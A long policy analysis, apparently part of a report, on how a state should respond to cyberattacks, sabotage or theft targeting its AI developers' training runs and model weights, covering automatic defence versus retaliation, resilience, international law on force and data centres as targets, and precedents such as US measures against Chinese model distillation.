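Before any attack, a government and its country's AI developers can agree on what an engineer or a program may do without asking permission. The actions best suited to this do little harm if the alarm is false and can be reversed the next day.

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machines that hold the weights | Customers may lose service for some hours | A senior engineer reviews it the same day |
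| Revoke credentials | Staff cannot work until they prove who they are | Emergency accounts stay available |
| Halt a training run | Chips stand idle | The developer saves the current state first and restarts within a day unless it finds a problem |
| Block the attacking servers and ask their host to disconnect them | Small, unless an innocent customer also uses them | The block expires unless someone renews it |
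| Disrupt the attacking servers remotely | May damage a bystander's system in another country | Only while an attack is under way, with temporary effects and approval from an official on duty |

Remote disruption is the hardest case. It counts as part of stopping the attack because it can interrupt a theft in progress. But intruders often work through other people's machines, and the server receiving A's data could belong to a hospital in a friendly country. Remote disruption also raises legal questions that the other four mostly avoid, so A should settle the conditions for using it with its lawyers beforehand.

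Public accusations, sanctions, cyberattacks on B's own systems and any use of force should wait for leaders to decide, because they depend on who was responsible and are hard to take back.

The test for suspicious training runs described earlier shows why the two groups need different rules. Only about 16% of its alarms were real. Suppose halting a run loses one day and unnoticed sabotage loses 42. Halting automatically is then well worthwhile, because it saves an average of 6.5 days for each day lost. A rule that retaliated after every alarm would punish someone for an ordinary failure more than five times in six.

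Automatic defence has its own dangers. If B learns that a certain kind of alarm stops training, it can set off that alarm repeatedly and delay A without corrupting anything. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, that in critical systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. A developer can restart from a saved copy on separate machines while it investigates, so that a false alarm delays training by hours rather than days. Expelling an intruder at once also prevents investigators from watching what it does, which might show who sent it. A could allow investigators to keep watching an intruder who can reach only staff email, and require immediate disconnection of one who can reach the weights.

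Governments are already planning for faster defence. Anne Keast-Butler, head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint for "machine speed cyber defence" in a lecture reported in LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good*. The agency's National Cyber Security Centre describes AI agents that look for weaknesses and others that defend against threats in real time. These defensive plans do not require a machine to choose whom to punish.

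### The case for automatic retaliation, and against it

A government could go further and programme its systems to retaliate automatically. The best argument for this is that it makes the threat of retaliation more credible. Suppose state A can identify state B as the attacker after 40% of intrusions, but B thinks A's leaders will then retaliate only half the time. B therefore expects a 20% chance of punishment. If B would lose 200 units when punished, its expected loss is 40 units, which is less than the 50 it expects to gain from theft. If A retaliated automatically after every identification, B's expected loss would rise to 80 units and it would hold back.

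Speed can also matter when a cyberattack prepares the way for something bigger. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which members of two congressional committees played Washington and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent concentrated its first attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. This gave Beijing time while American leaders tried to work out whether it was a signal, preparation for war or the start of an attack.

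In that exercise, Washington needed to get its ports working and its forces moving, and an automatic counterattack would have done neither. A has even less reason to hurry after an intrusion into an AI developer, because the intrusion leaves A's means of retaliation untouched. A can still impose sanctions or expel diplomats a month later.

Credibility does not require speed either. A could commit to imposing a minimum penalty once its confidence in attribution passes a stated level, and set a date by which leaders must decide. B would then face nearly the same certainty of punishment as under an automatic system, and A would have time to discover that it had the wrong state. An automatic system acting at A's present 82% confidence would not give A that time.

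C could also exploit an automatic system. If C learns what evidence triggers A's retaliation against B, it can plant that evidence and cause A's system to retaliate. An intruder might also tamper with the system itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon writes that a state whose systems malfunction may not know whether an enemy has penetrated them or the fault is its own. He thinks this doubt could make states slightly more cautious about starting complex military operations. A state that had automated the decision to retaliate would have no chance to hesitate for this reason.

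The danger grows when both sides automate their replies. Suppose A and B each have a system that answers any cyberattack ten minutes after detecting it. Each government programmes its system to inflict only 90% of the damage it measured, so that an exchange would die out if the measurements were accurate. If both systems overestimate damage by 25%, because they count faults that the attack did not cause, each reply is 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times as severe as the one before. If the first attack does one unit of damage, the 34th reply does more than 50 units, less than six hours later and without a decision by either government. The exchange would fade only if the overestimate were below about 11%, and neither government could be sure of the other's error.

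Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that wars do not start by accident, and that strong historical evidence supports this. Leaders choose war, so deterrence works by influencing their choice. This is reassuring about most cyber incidents, because a government that receives an ambiguous report can stop and think. But the evidence comes from conflicts in which people made the decisions, and automatic retaliation would remove the pause that probably prevented accidental wars. If A insists on some automatic response, it can at least allow only one automatic reply and require a person to approve the next.

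### Riding out an attack

During the Cold War, a government that feared losing its nuclear missiles in a surprise attack had reason to launch them at the first warning, which might be false. Submarines and other weapons that could survive an attack reduced the pressure to launch early, because the government could wait, check the warning and retaliate later. Mazarr argues that this ability to retaliate after an attack kept the nuclear peace.

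Frelinger and Mueller drew on these Cold War developments for their AGI Rideout strategy, which combines a resilient AI industry with defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave later leaders as many options as possible.

To ride out an attack on training compute, a developer needs another place to train and a saved copy of the run to resume from. Suppose A's developer is 60 days into a 100-day run when a strike destroys the site, and rebuilding takes 180 days. The developer may have saved the run's state every day at another location, and it may also have a spare site that runs at half the speed.

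| Preparation | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| Daily saved states, no spare site | 181 days |
| Daily saved states and a half-speed spare site | 42 days |

A is about eight months ahead of B, so a 240-day delay would use up its whole lead. A's leaders would be under heavy pressure to hit B's data centres immediately to restore it. If a spare site cut the delay to 42 days, A would keep most of its lead, and its leaders could take a month to find out who launched the strike. The spare site also gives B less to gain from attacking.

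Saved states also help against covert degradation if they go back far enough. In A's case the corruption lasted six weeks, so a developer that kept only the last month's copies would have had no clean one left. CSIS recommends backups that nobody can alter and regular tests of restoring an earlier model, because a developer may otherwise discover during an emergency that its copies don't work.

A half-speed site for a frontier model is expensive, since it is itself one of the largest data centres in the world. The developer can use it to serve customers and switch it to training in an emergency, but the customers then lose service. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous review of the Rideout strategy, objects that dispersal and redundancy divert money and engineers from a competitive race. It also raises the possibility that AI could begin to improve itself so fast that a country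 which survives an attack can never catch up. The second objection is more serious, because riding out a six-week delay is sensible when rivals are months apart but would be much less so if six weeks decided the outcome.

Resilience doesn't help against the theft of weights, because it restores what an attacker has destroyed and theft leaves A's copy intact. B's stolen copy is just as useful to it whether A has one training site or five, and each extra saved state is another file B could steal. Against theft, A has to rely on making the weights harder to reach and disconnecting the intruder in time. The other half of the Rideout strategy would help somewhat, because defences against AI-enabled weapons would limit what B could do with a stolen model, but they would not restore A's commercial lead.

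If B steals A's model weights, A still has no reason to retaliate within hours, since bombing a server building would not delete copies held elsewhere. But A does have reason not to wait a year, because restricting the chips B needs to run the model will do more good in the second month than in the twelfth.

### The first month in the invented case

Suppose A had made these arrangements before the intrusion. The timeline starts when an engineer finds the altered training data and the edited log.

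| Time | Stopping the attack | Answering it | What A knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The developer saves the state of the run and halts it, isolates the weights, revokes the compromised account, copies the logs to a separate system and calls the government's duty officer | Nothing | Someone tampered with the run |
| First day | Engineers look for other compromised accounts. A warns its other AI developers and asks the country hosting the rented server to preserve its contents | Leaders receive a briefing and agree to accuse nobody yet | B 60%, C 25%, anyone else 15% |
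| First week | The developer rebuilds its systems. The host reports that someone has already wiped the server | Leaders set the standard of proof for each possible response and fix a date for a decision | B 82%, or 67% if its methods are easy to imitate; a 40% chance that the weights are gone |
| First month | After three weeks of checks, training resumes from the last clean copy. That copy was already seven weeks old when the engineer found the tampering, so the run is now about ten weeks behind schedule | Leaders choose a response on the fixed date, using only options that the evidence supports | Whatever intelligence has added about who gave the order |

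On the first day, A asks for the rented server, which serves both purposes. The request is partly an investigation, and it is urgent because an intruder can wipe a server in minutes. A wiped server leaves A unable to tell whether the missing 1.5 terabytes held the model. If the developer had found the intrusion a few weeks earlier, A might have been able to find out from the server.

In the first week, A can also send B a private message that doesn't accuse it, for example one that describes the intrusion and asks what B knows. This gives B a chance to help if it is innocent or to stop if it is guilty. The message also alerts a guilty B, which may then remove evidence, so A should first secure what it can.

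The plan can fail because containment is too slow, as when an engineer who sees data leaving has to find a lawyer, a board member and a ministry official before disconnecting anything. At one gigabit per second, even the uncompressed weights would be gone in nine hours. A state can test for this by running a drill on a weekend night and timing how long the developer takes to isolate the weights after the alarm.

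In a rushed response, ministers start discussing targets before investigators have given a figure for their confidence, or a public promise to respond "within days" sets the timetable. Leaders may feel they have to match the speed of the attack, but sanctions would hurt B as much on day thirty as on day three.

A may also never respond, which is easy to overlook once training has resumed and press coverage has faded. The fixed date guards against this because A's leaders would then have to make a decision, even if they decided to do nothing.

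## What international law allows

Before its leaders choose a response, A needs to know which responses would be lawful. No treaty deals specifically with attacks on AI models or training sites, so A's lawyers have to apply general rules. They can work through five questions:

1. Did the act break international law?
2. Was it a use of force?
3. Was it grave enough to be an armed attack?
4. Is a state legally responsible for it?
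5. Would the response be necessary and proportionate?

A state whose AI training compute or model weights are attacked may in any case respond with retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. If another state broke international law, the victim state may also take countermeasures against it. If that other state launched an armed attack, the victim state may use force in self-defence.

### Retorsion, countermeasures and self-defence

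Expelling diplomats and imposing most sanctions are acts of retorsion, which A may take at any time without proving that B did anything wrong, unless one of its treaties forbids them. In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that American economic pressure on Nicaragua, including a 90% cut in its sugar quota and later a total trade embargo, did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But it also found that the embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty. A's lawyers should therefore check its trade agreements with B before ministers announce sanctions.

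A countermeasure is an act that would otherwise be unlawful, such as closing A's airports to B's airlines in breach of an aviation treaty. The International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility set the conditions:

- A must call on B to stop and to repair the harm, and must offer to negotiate unless the matter is urgent.
- The measure must be in proportion to the injury, and reversible as far as possible.
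- It must not involve force.
- A must end it once B complies.

Countermeasures must aim to make B obey the law, not to punish it, so they are poorly suited to deterrence by punishment. But a state that breaks the law also owes compensation, so A could keep its airports closed until B paid for the ten lost weeks. The greater danger for A is blaming the wrong state. If C corrupted the run, A has broken its treaty with B without legal justification, and B may take countermeasures of its own.

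Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Unless the Security Council authorises force, a state that uses it has to rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The state must report its action to the Council immediately. The force must also be proportionate and necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack.

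The right of self-defence does not cover revenge, and in a 1970 declaration the UN General Assembly affirmed that states must refrain from forcible reprisals. If state A destroyed state B's server building a month after expelling B's intruder, A could claim self-defence only by showing that it had suffered an armed attack and that force was necessary to prevent another.

### The gap between force and an armed attack

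In the Nicaragua case, the Court treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. It found that arming and training rebels was a use of force, but that supplying them with weapons was not an armed attack. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if its "scale and effects" match those of an attack by regular troops.

A could therefore suffer a use of force that gives it no right of self-defence. Suppose B's drone destroys a transformer outside A's training site, hurting nobody but stopping the machines for two days. The Court held that third states may not use force in response to such lesser acts, but it did not decide what the victim itself may do. In a separate opinion in 2003, Judge Bruno Simma argued that a victim may respond to a small attack with limited force, immediately and without help from allies. The International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures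 do not allow the use of force.

The United States rejects the Court's threshold. According to Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual*, the American military's legal manual repeats State Department legal adviser Harold Koh's 2012 view that self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. On this view, A could strike the drone's launch site if necessary to prevent another attack.

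Supporters of the American position argue that a high threshold lets B do moderate damage repeatedly without risking a forcible response. Opponents argue that a low threshold makes it easier for a minor incident to become a war. Necessity and proportionality narrow the practical difference between the two views, because even on the American view A may use only the force it needs. But if A follows the American view and B follows the Court's, B may see A's strike on its launch site as the first armed attack and claim self-defence too.

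### Proving the case

The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) shows how hard it is to prove a claim of self-defence. In 1987 a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and in 1988 an American warship struck a mine. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident.

The Court held that a state claiming self-defence must prove that the other state attacked it. It found insufficient evidence that Iran had fired the missile. Searchers had found other mines near the damaged warship with serial numbers matching Iranian ones, but the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iraq had been laying mines as well. The Court was also unconvinced that the platforms had an important military role. It thought the 1988 operation, which destroyed two Iranian frigates as well as platforms,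 was disproportionate to the mining, which had damaged one ship and killed no one. Iran still won no compensation, because the American attacks had not interrupted the trade protected by its treaty with the United States.

A's evidence against B has the same weakness, because C could have left it. The Court set no percentage, but 82% would probably be too low to justify force. But few disputes of this kind reach the Court, because both states must accept its jurisdiction. A would more often have to persuade allies, and it can show them intelligence that it would not want to give a court.

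If the intruders were not B's officials, A would also have to prove that B was responsible for their actions. The United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua and helped to plan some of their operations. The Court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of humanitarian law without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. Under that standard, A would have to show that B controlled the intrusion itself, not merely that it paid the intruders.

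These rules also affect A's plan to disrupt attacking servers remotely. If a server is in a friendly country, the simplest course is for A to get that country's consent. Otherwise A might plead necessity, which it could do without knowing who attacked. It would have to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that the action did not seriously harm the other country's essential interests. No court has decided whether a private company's model weights are an essential interest. A's case would be stronger if its armed forces depended on the model.

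### Theft, corrupted training and bombing

International law has no general ban on spying between states. Dunlap (2015), in *Cyber Operations and the New Defense*, writes that the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual treats intrusions that only gather information like traditional intelligence work, which normally breaks the target's domestic law but not international law. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of cyber law by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, takes a similar view but notes that the method of spying may be unlawful.

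Some states are stricter. In 2024 the African Union declared it unlawful for a state to gain any unauthorised access to computer systems on another's territory. If A takes that view, it can claim a right to countermeasures against the theft. Copying a file destroys nothing, so the theft hardly ever justifies force, however valuable the weights are. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies. That was a political promise, so breaking it would justify retorsion but not, by itself, countermeasures.

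Corrupting a training run is harder to classify. If B's agents altered data on A's territory and ruined weeks of work, many governments would call it a violation of A's sovereignty. The British government has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. On that view, A would have to show unlawful intervention, which requires coercion over a matter that A is entitled to decide for itself. A could say that B was trying to force it to slow its AI programme. B could reply that sabotage A was never supposed to notice cannot force a change of policy.

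Corrupting A's training run is probably not a use of force. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical use of force. Some of the manual's experts thought Stuxnet had reached the level of an armed attack, but Stuxnet broke machines, while the corrupted run left A's chips intact. France and the Netherlands have said that an operation without physical effects might qualify as a use of force in some circumstances. A could make a much stronger case if intruders turned off the cooling and burned out thousands of chips.

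Bombing a training site is a use of force, and very likely an armed attack unless the damage is slight, even if a private company owns the site. If the site is outside the company's home country, however, the host country is the victim. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice distinguished ships that sailed under the American flag from ships that Americans merely owned. So if state B bombed a data centre that a company from state A had built in another country, that country would probably have to ask state A for help before state A could use force in collective self-defence.

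| Act | Unlawful? | Use of force? | Armed attack? | Strongest lawful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Usually not, though some states disagree | No | No | Retorsion; countermeasures if the intrusion was unlawful |
| Corrupting a training run | Probably | Probably not | Very unlikely | Countermeasures |
| Destroying chips by hacking the cooling | Yes | Probably | Possibly, if the damage is severe | Countermeasures; self-defence if it is an armed attack |
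| Bombing the site | Yes | Yes | Very likely | Self-defence |

On the present evidence, A has no legal case for using force against B. A can impose sanctions now. It can also take countermeasures in response to the corrupted training run, but it risks having blamed the wrong state.

### Force against a future threat

Many states accept that a country may defend itself before an attack lands. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes self-defence as a response to an "actual or imminent" armed attack. The classic test comes from a nineteenth-century dispute over the steamer *Caroline*, in which the American Secretary of State argued that the need to act must leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Most of the Tallinn experts would allow a state to act at its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some time away, provided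 the opponent has decided to attack.

Preventive force has much less support, because it targets a danger that may never arise. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would produce weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The main objection is that power shifts all the time, so if states could attack whenever a rival's growing strength frightened them, almost any state could find a reason to do so, and its rival would have the same right to strike first.

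International law poses a problem for MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage. Training a powerful model is not an armed attack, so state B could not lawfully bomb state A's training site merely because it feared A's next model. B would need strong evidence that A had decided to use the model for an armed attack and that waiting would remove B's last chance to stop it. Even threatening to bomb the site would probably be illegal, because the International Court of Justice stated in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Covert sabotage that damages nothing is less clearly prohibited, though its legal position is weaker than its supporters might like.

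### Data centres as targets in war

Once a war begins, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, and it binds aggressor and victim equally. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies that law's two-part test to Iran's strikes in the Gulf. A data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Otherwise it is a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful.

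A data centre can meet the test through its current or intended future use, such as running targeting software or processing military intelligence. If A's developer trained a model at a site last year and the army now runs it somewhere else, that training does not make the site a target. If the developer is training a new model there for the army, the site probably is a target. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that the attacker needs reliable evidence of intended military use, so training a general-purpose model that the army might one day use is not enough.

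An attacker must assess each site separately, because a company's contract with an army does not turn all its buildings into military objectives. The Intercept (2026) reports that a semi-official Iranian news agency listed dozens of technology facilities in the region as suitable targets. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Amazon hosts Maven, an American military AI system, but there is no public evidence that Maven was hosted in the buildings Iran hit.

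The American government interprets the test for a lawful military target more broadly than most. It accepts attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it, while most states think the link between revenue and fighting is too remote. If AI companies became a large source of tax revenue or exports, an enemy could use the American argument to justify attacking American data centres.

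The prevailing rule is to treat a site as civilian in case of doubt. Iranian state television reported that Iran had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, but an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. Vincent Boulanin, an expert on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the Amazon sites were very likely purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. Just Security's analysis is more cautious, because nobody has published what ran on the servers. Under that analysis, the strikes were illegal if the sites had no military use and almost certainly would not have acquired one.

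Ukraine's strikes on three Yandex data centres raise similar doubts. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports that Ukraine aimed to disrupt military planning and communications, which could justify an attack if the sites supported those activities. But Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes* reports that an official told Politico Ukraine also wanted to show it could respond in kind. That is not a military advantage, and both countries have signed a treaty that bans reprisals against civilian objects. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, thinks the strikes probably broke the law. Mačák adds that hosting propaganda accounts does not make a data centre a military target.

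Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Military use of some of the servers normally makes the whole building a military objective, even if most of its customers are civilians. An attack on it must still be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

States disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose a building holds 1,000 servers and the army uses 100 of them. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the other 900, because they treat the building as a single military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it, and would expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the army's servers. Both views count harm to people inside the building and foreseeable deaths elsewhere.

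When a state weighs the civilian harm a strike might cause, the loss of banking apps would not normally count, but the failure of a hospital's systems could. After Russia struck a Kyiv data centre in September 2026, it claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site. Ukraine's foreign minister replied that data centres carry urgent warnings of missiles and drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. If Russia's claim is true, the site could have been a military objective, but Russia would still have had to weigh the lives that might be lost without those warnings.

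The same rules protect the power and water that a training site uses. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants over Russian strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The Independent reports that the judges found reasonable grounds to believe the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where an installation was a military objective. Nuclear power stations have additional protection because an attack could release radiation, so an enemy could not treat a reactor as an ordinary target just because it supplied a data centre.

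A can strengthen its own legal position before a war. Governments must take feasible steps to keep military activity away from civilians. South Korea, for example, built a separate data centre for its defence ministry. If A's army ran its models on its own machines, an enemy would have less excuse to bomb the developer's training site. Backups also help, because destroying one copy of a military system brings little advantage if the army can switch to another.

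## Choosing a response

A has no legal grounds for force on its present evidence, but the law still allows milder responses, from a private warning to interference with B's own AI programme. A's leaders must choose among them while 82% sure that B corrupted the training run, or 67% sure if B's methods are easy to imitate.

### The options short of force

| Option | What it can achieve | Main cost to A | Can A undo it? | Certainty needed |
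|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | May stop an operation still under way | May reveal how A found the intruder | Almost entirely | Low |
| Public blame | Brings in allies and alerts other developers | Exposes evidence and invites countercharges | Only partly, because a retraction leaves some damage | Better than even, with evidence A can publish |
| Indictment | Puts detailed evidence on record and makes travel risky for the accused | Exposes evidence; B may charge A's officials | Yes, prosecutors can drop charges | High, for each person charged |
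| Sanctions and export controls | Cost B money and slow its AI developers | Lost trade; B may cut off supplies that A needs | Mostly, though lost customers may not return | Moderate |
| Cyber disruption | Puts the attackers' servers out of action for days or weeks | Uses up secret access and may harm bystanders | Partly | Fairly high |
| Retaliation in kind | Delays B's next model | Uses up secret access and invites more sabotage | Partly, if B has clean copies | High |

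A private warning is most useful while an operation is still going on, because B can stop without admitting that it started. The warning need not accuse B, so it does little harm if B is not responsible. But the warning takes nothing away from B, and C never hears of it.

Besides embarrassing B, public blame can give allies a reason to join in sanctions and show other developers which methods to look for. But publicly proving who was responsible is harder for the US government than working it out, according to *AI Security Priorities*.

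An indictment makes a stronger public case than a press statement because prosecutors must describe what named people did, but this also requires more evidence. A may be sure that B's security service was responsible without knowing which individuals carried out the attack. B is also unlikely to hand anyone over. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends against leading with indictments in the Chinese case, because they would be difficult to enforce.

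Sanctions freeze assets or forbid dealings with a person or company, while export controls limit what A's companies may sell. The main American export control tool is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Officials usually refuse the licence. To list an organisation, they need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy, a much lower standard than a criminal court requires.

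Export controls may also stop B from offering a stolen model to millions of customers or training it further, but they are unlikely to stop an intelligence agency from using it.

Cyber disruption means breaking into the attackers' own systems to delete their tools or cut their connections. It hurts the people responsible more directly than sanctions do, but they can rebuild, and they may learn how A got in. In 2018 US Cyber Command cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, around the day of the midterm elections, but the agency soon came back online. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes an August memorandum that lets federal law enforcement use cyber tools against foreign criminal groups, with help from private companies. Such a power would suit A if the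 intruders turned out to be criminals, but it does not cover operations against states.

Retaliation in kind would mean corrupting one of B's training runs. A can do this soon after the attack only if its agencies are already inside B's networks, because gaining access can take months. If they are not, A has to break in first, and B may discover the intrusion while tensions are high. The legal conditions for countermeasures also limit A to reversible acts meant to make B comply.

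### What earlier responses achieved

In November 2014 hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published stolen emails, apparently to stop the release of a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea 25 days later. President Obama promised a proportionate response, and in January 2015 he imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals. In 2018 prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, who has not stood trial.

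None of this seems to have deterred North Korea. American prosecutors say the same group stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and released the WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world in 2017. The sanctions probably had little effect because the United States had almost no trade with North Korea left to cut.

The response to Russia's interference in the 2016 election was slower and used more of the options. In September, Obama privately told President Putin to stop. The intelligence agencies publicly blamed Russia in October, while WikiLeaks was still publishing stolen emails. In late December, Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian properties and imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence services. Prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers in 2018. The intelligence agencies had judged the interference a significant escalation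 from Russia's earlier operations, according to a 2018 speech published by American Rhetoric, but most of the penalties came after the election, too late to stop the interference.

Russia also tried to influence the 2020 election, but American intelligence agencies saw no persistent effort to break into election systems like the one in 2016. Punishment may have contributed to that, but US states had also improved their security, and nobody can separate the two effects.

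The American response to Chinese commercial espionage had the best result. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China did not hand them over, and it suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. In the summer of 2015 American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. Before President Xi's visit to Washington that September, China sent a senior security official to negotiate. The two presidents then agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The United States never imposed the sanctions.

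In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that network break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had contributed. In November 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, said that China had broken the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two hackers linked to China's civilian intelligence service with a long campaign against technology companies and their customers. Some of the work had probably moved from the army to more careful civilian hackers.

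Even so, the agreement may have secured a year or two of Chinese restraint while requiring little of the United States. China had a large trade to lose, the demand was narrow enough for it to accept, and Washington threatened a penalty it could still withhold. A would have the same advantages over B only if B trades heavily with A and can meet A's demand without humiliation.

### The campaign against distillation in 2026

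American measures against Chinese distillation are the closest recent precedent in AI. That case is easier for the defender than A's, because distillers copy a model's answers, not its weights, and leave a trail of queries.

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. After the White House memorandum in April, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies, according to the same article. The campaigns continued after this warning, including the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, which the warning had not named.

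In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's most advanced models to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports. Public accusations often draw countercharges, and American developers are vulnerable to them because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

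On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and described their methods. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that the advisory said the companies ran the campaigns "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, object that the advisory gave no evidence. They also report that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models, so sanctions would have hurt American companies too.

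By mid-October the United States had still not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou reports that developers were taking their own measures instead. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation history, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

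The strongest government measure was a chip rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which avoided the need to import them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of the computing power at a frontier training site. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to such a company.

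Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule abolished an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, a control the government had already said it would not enforce. In November the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting chips to China, on the Entity List. The listing was unrelated to distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quotes a former official who doubts that it will have much effect, though the article says other controls should still cut the company off.

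The first reported results came a week after the chip rule took effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, one of the six companies, had missed a November release date for its next flagship model, partly because developers' safeguards against distillation were working better. It also reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Both accounts come from anonymous sources. Z.AI still released a smaller model that week.

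If the accounts are right, the slowdown came from making distillation and computing power harder to get, which is deterrence by denial. Punishment had hardly begun. The only relevant case suggests that listing a company may not deter distillation. Z.AI had been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping China's military modernisation, and the September advisory accuses it of extracting billions of tokens from American models by the middle of 2026. But stopping distillation would not have got it off the list, because the United States had listed it for a different reason.

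The chip rule has the same weakness if the aim is to change behaviour. It applies to every company headquartered in China, so a company gains nothing by stopping distillation. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) links the tightening to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, who had opposed chip controls. Beijing therefore had little reason to see the rule as a response to distillation.

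Just Security proposes a more focused plan in three phases. The United States would first add to the Entity List the three companies that Anthropic named. It would then bar American cloud providers from renting them computing power for training, and impose sanctions on individual executives, engineers and operators of the fraudulent accounts. If the companies still did not stop, it would freeze their assets and threaten foreign firms that helped them. At each phase, the United States would state what the companies had to do to have the measures lifted, such as dismantling their account networks in a way outsiders could verify.

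The bill that a House committee advanced in April would allow sanctions without requiring them. Just Security supports this because a president can delay or withhold a penalty in exchange for better conduct. But a president can also withhold it for unrelated reasons. Washington has often traded export controls for something else. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and about six weeks later it suspended the change for a year after trade talks with China, as Swanson (2025) describes in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the licensing policy for some chips sold to China, ten months before the November rule tightened access abroad. Easily reversed penalties are safer to impose,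 but a rival that expects a quick reversal may wait for it instead of changing its conduct.

### Working out what each response is worth

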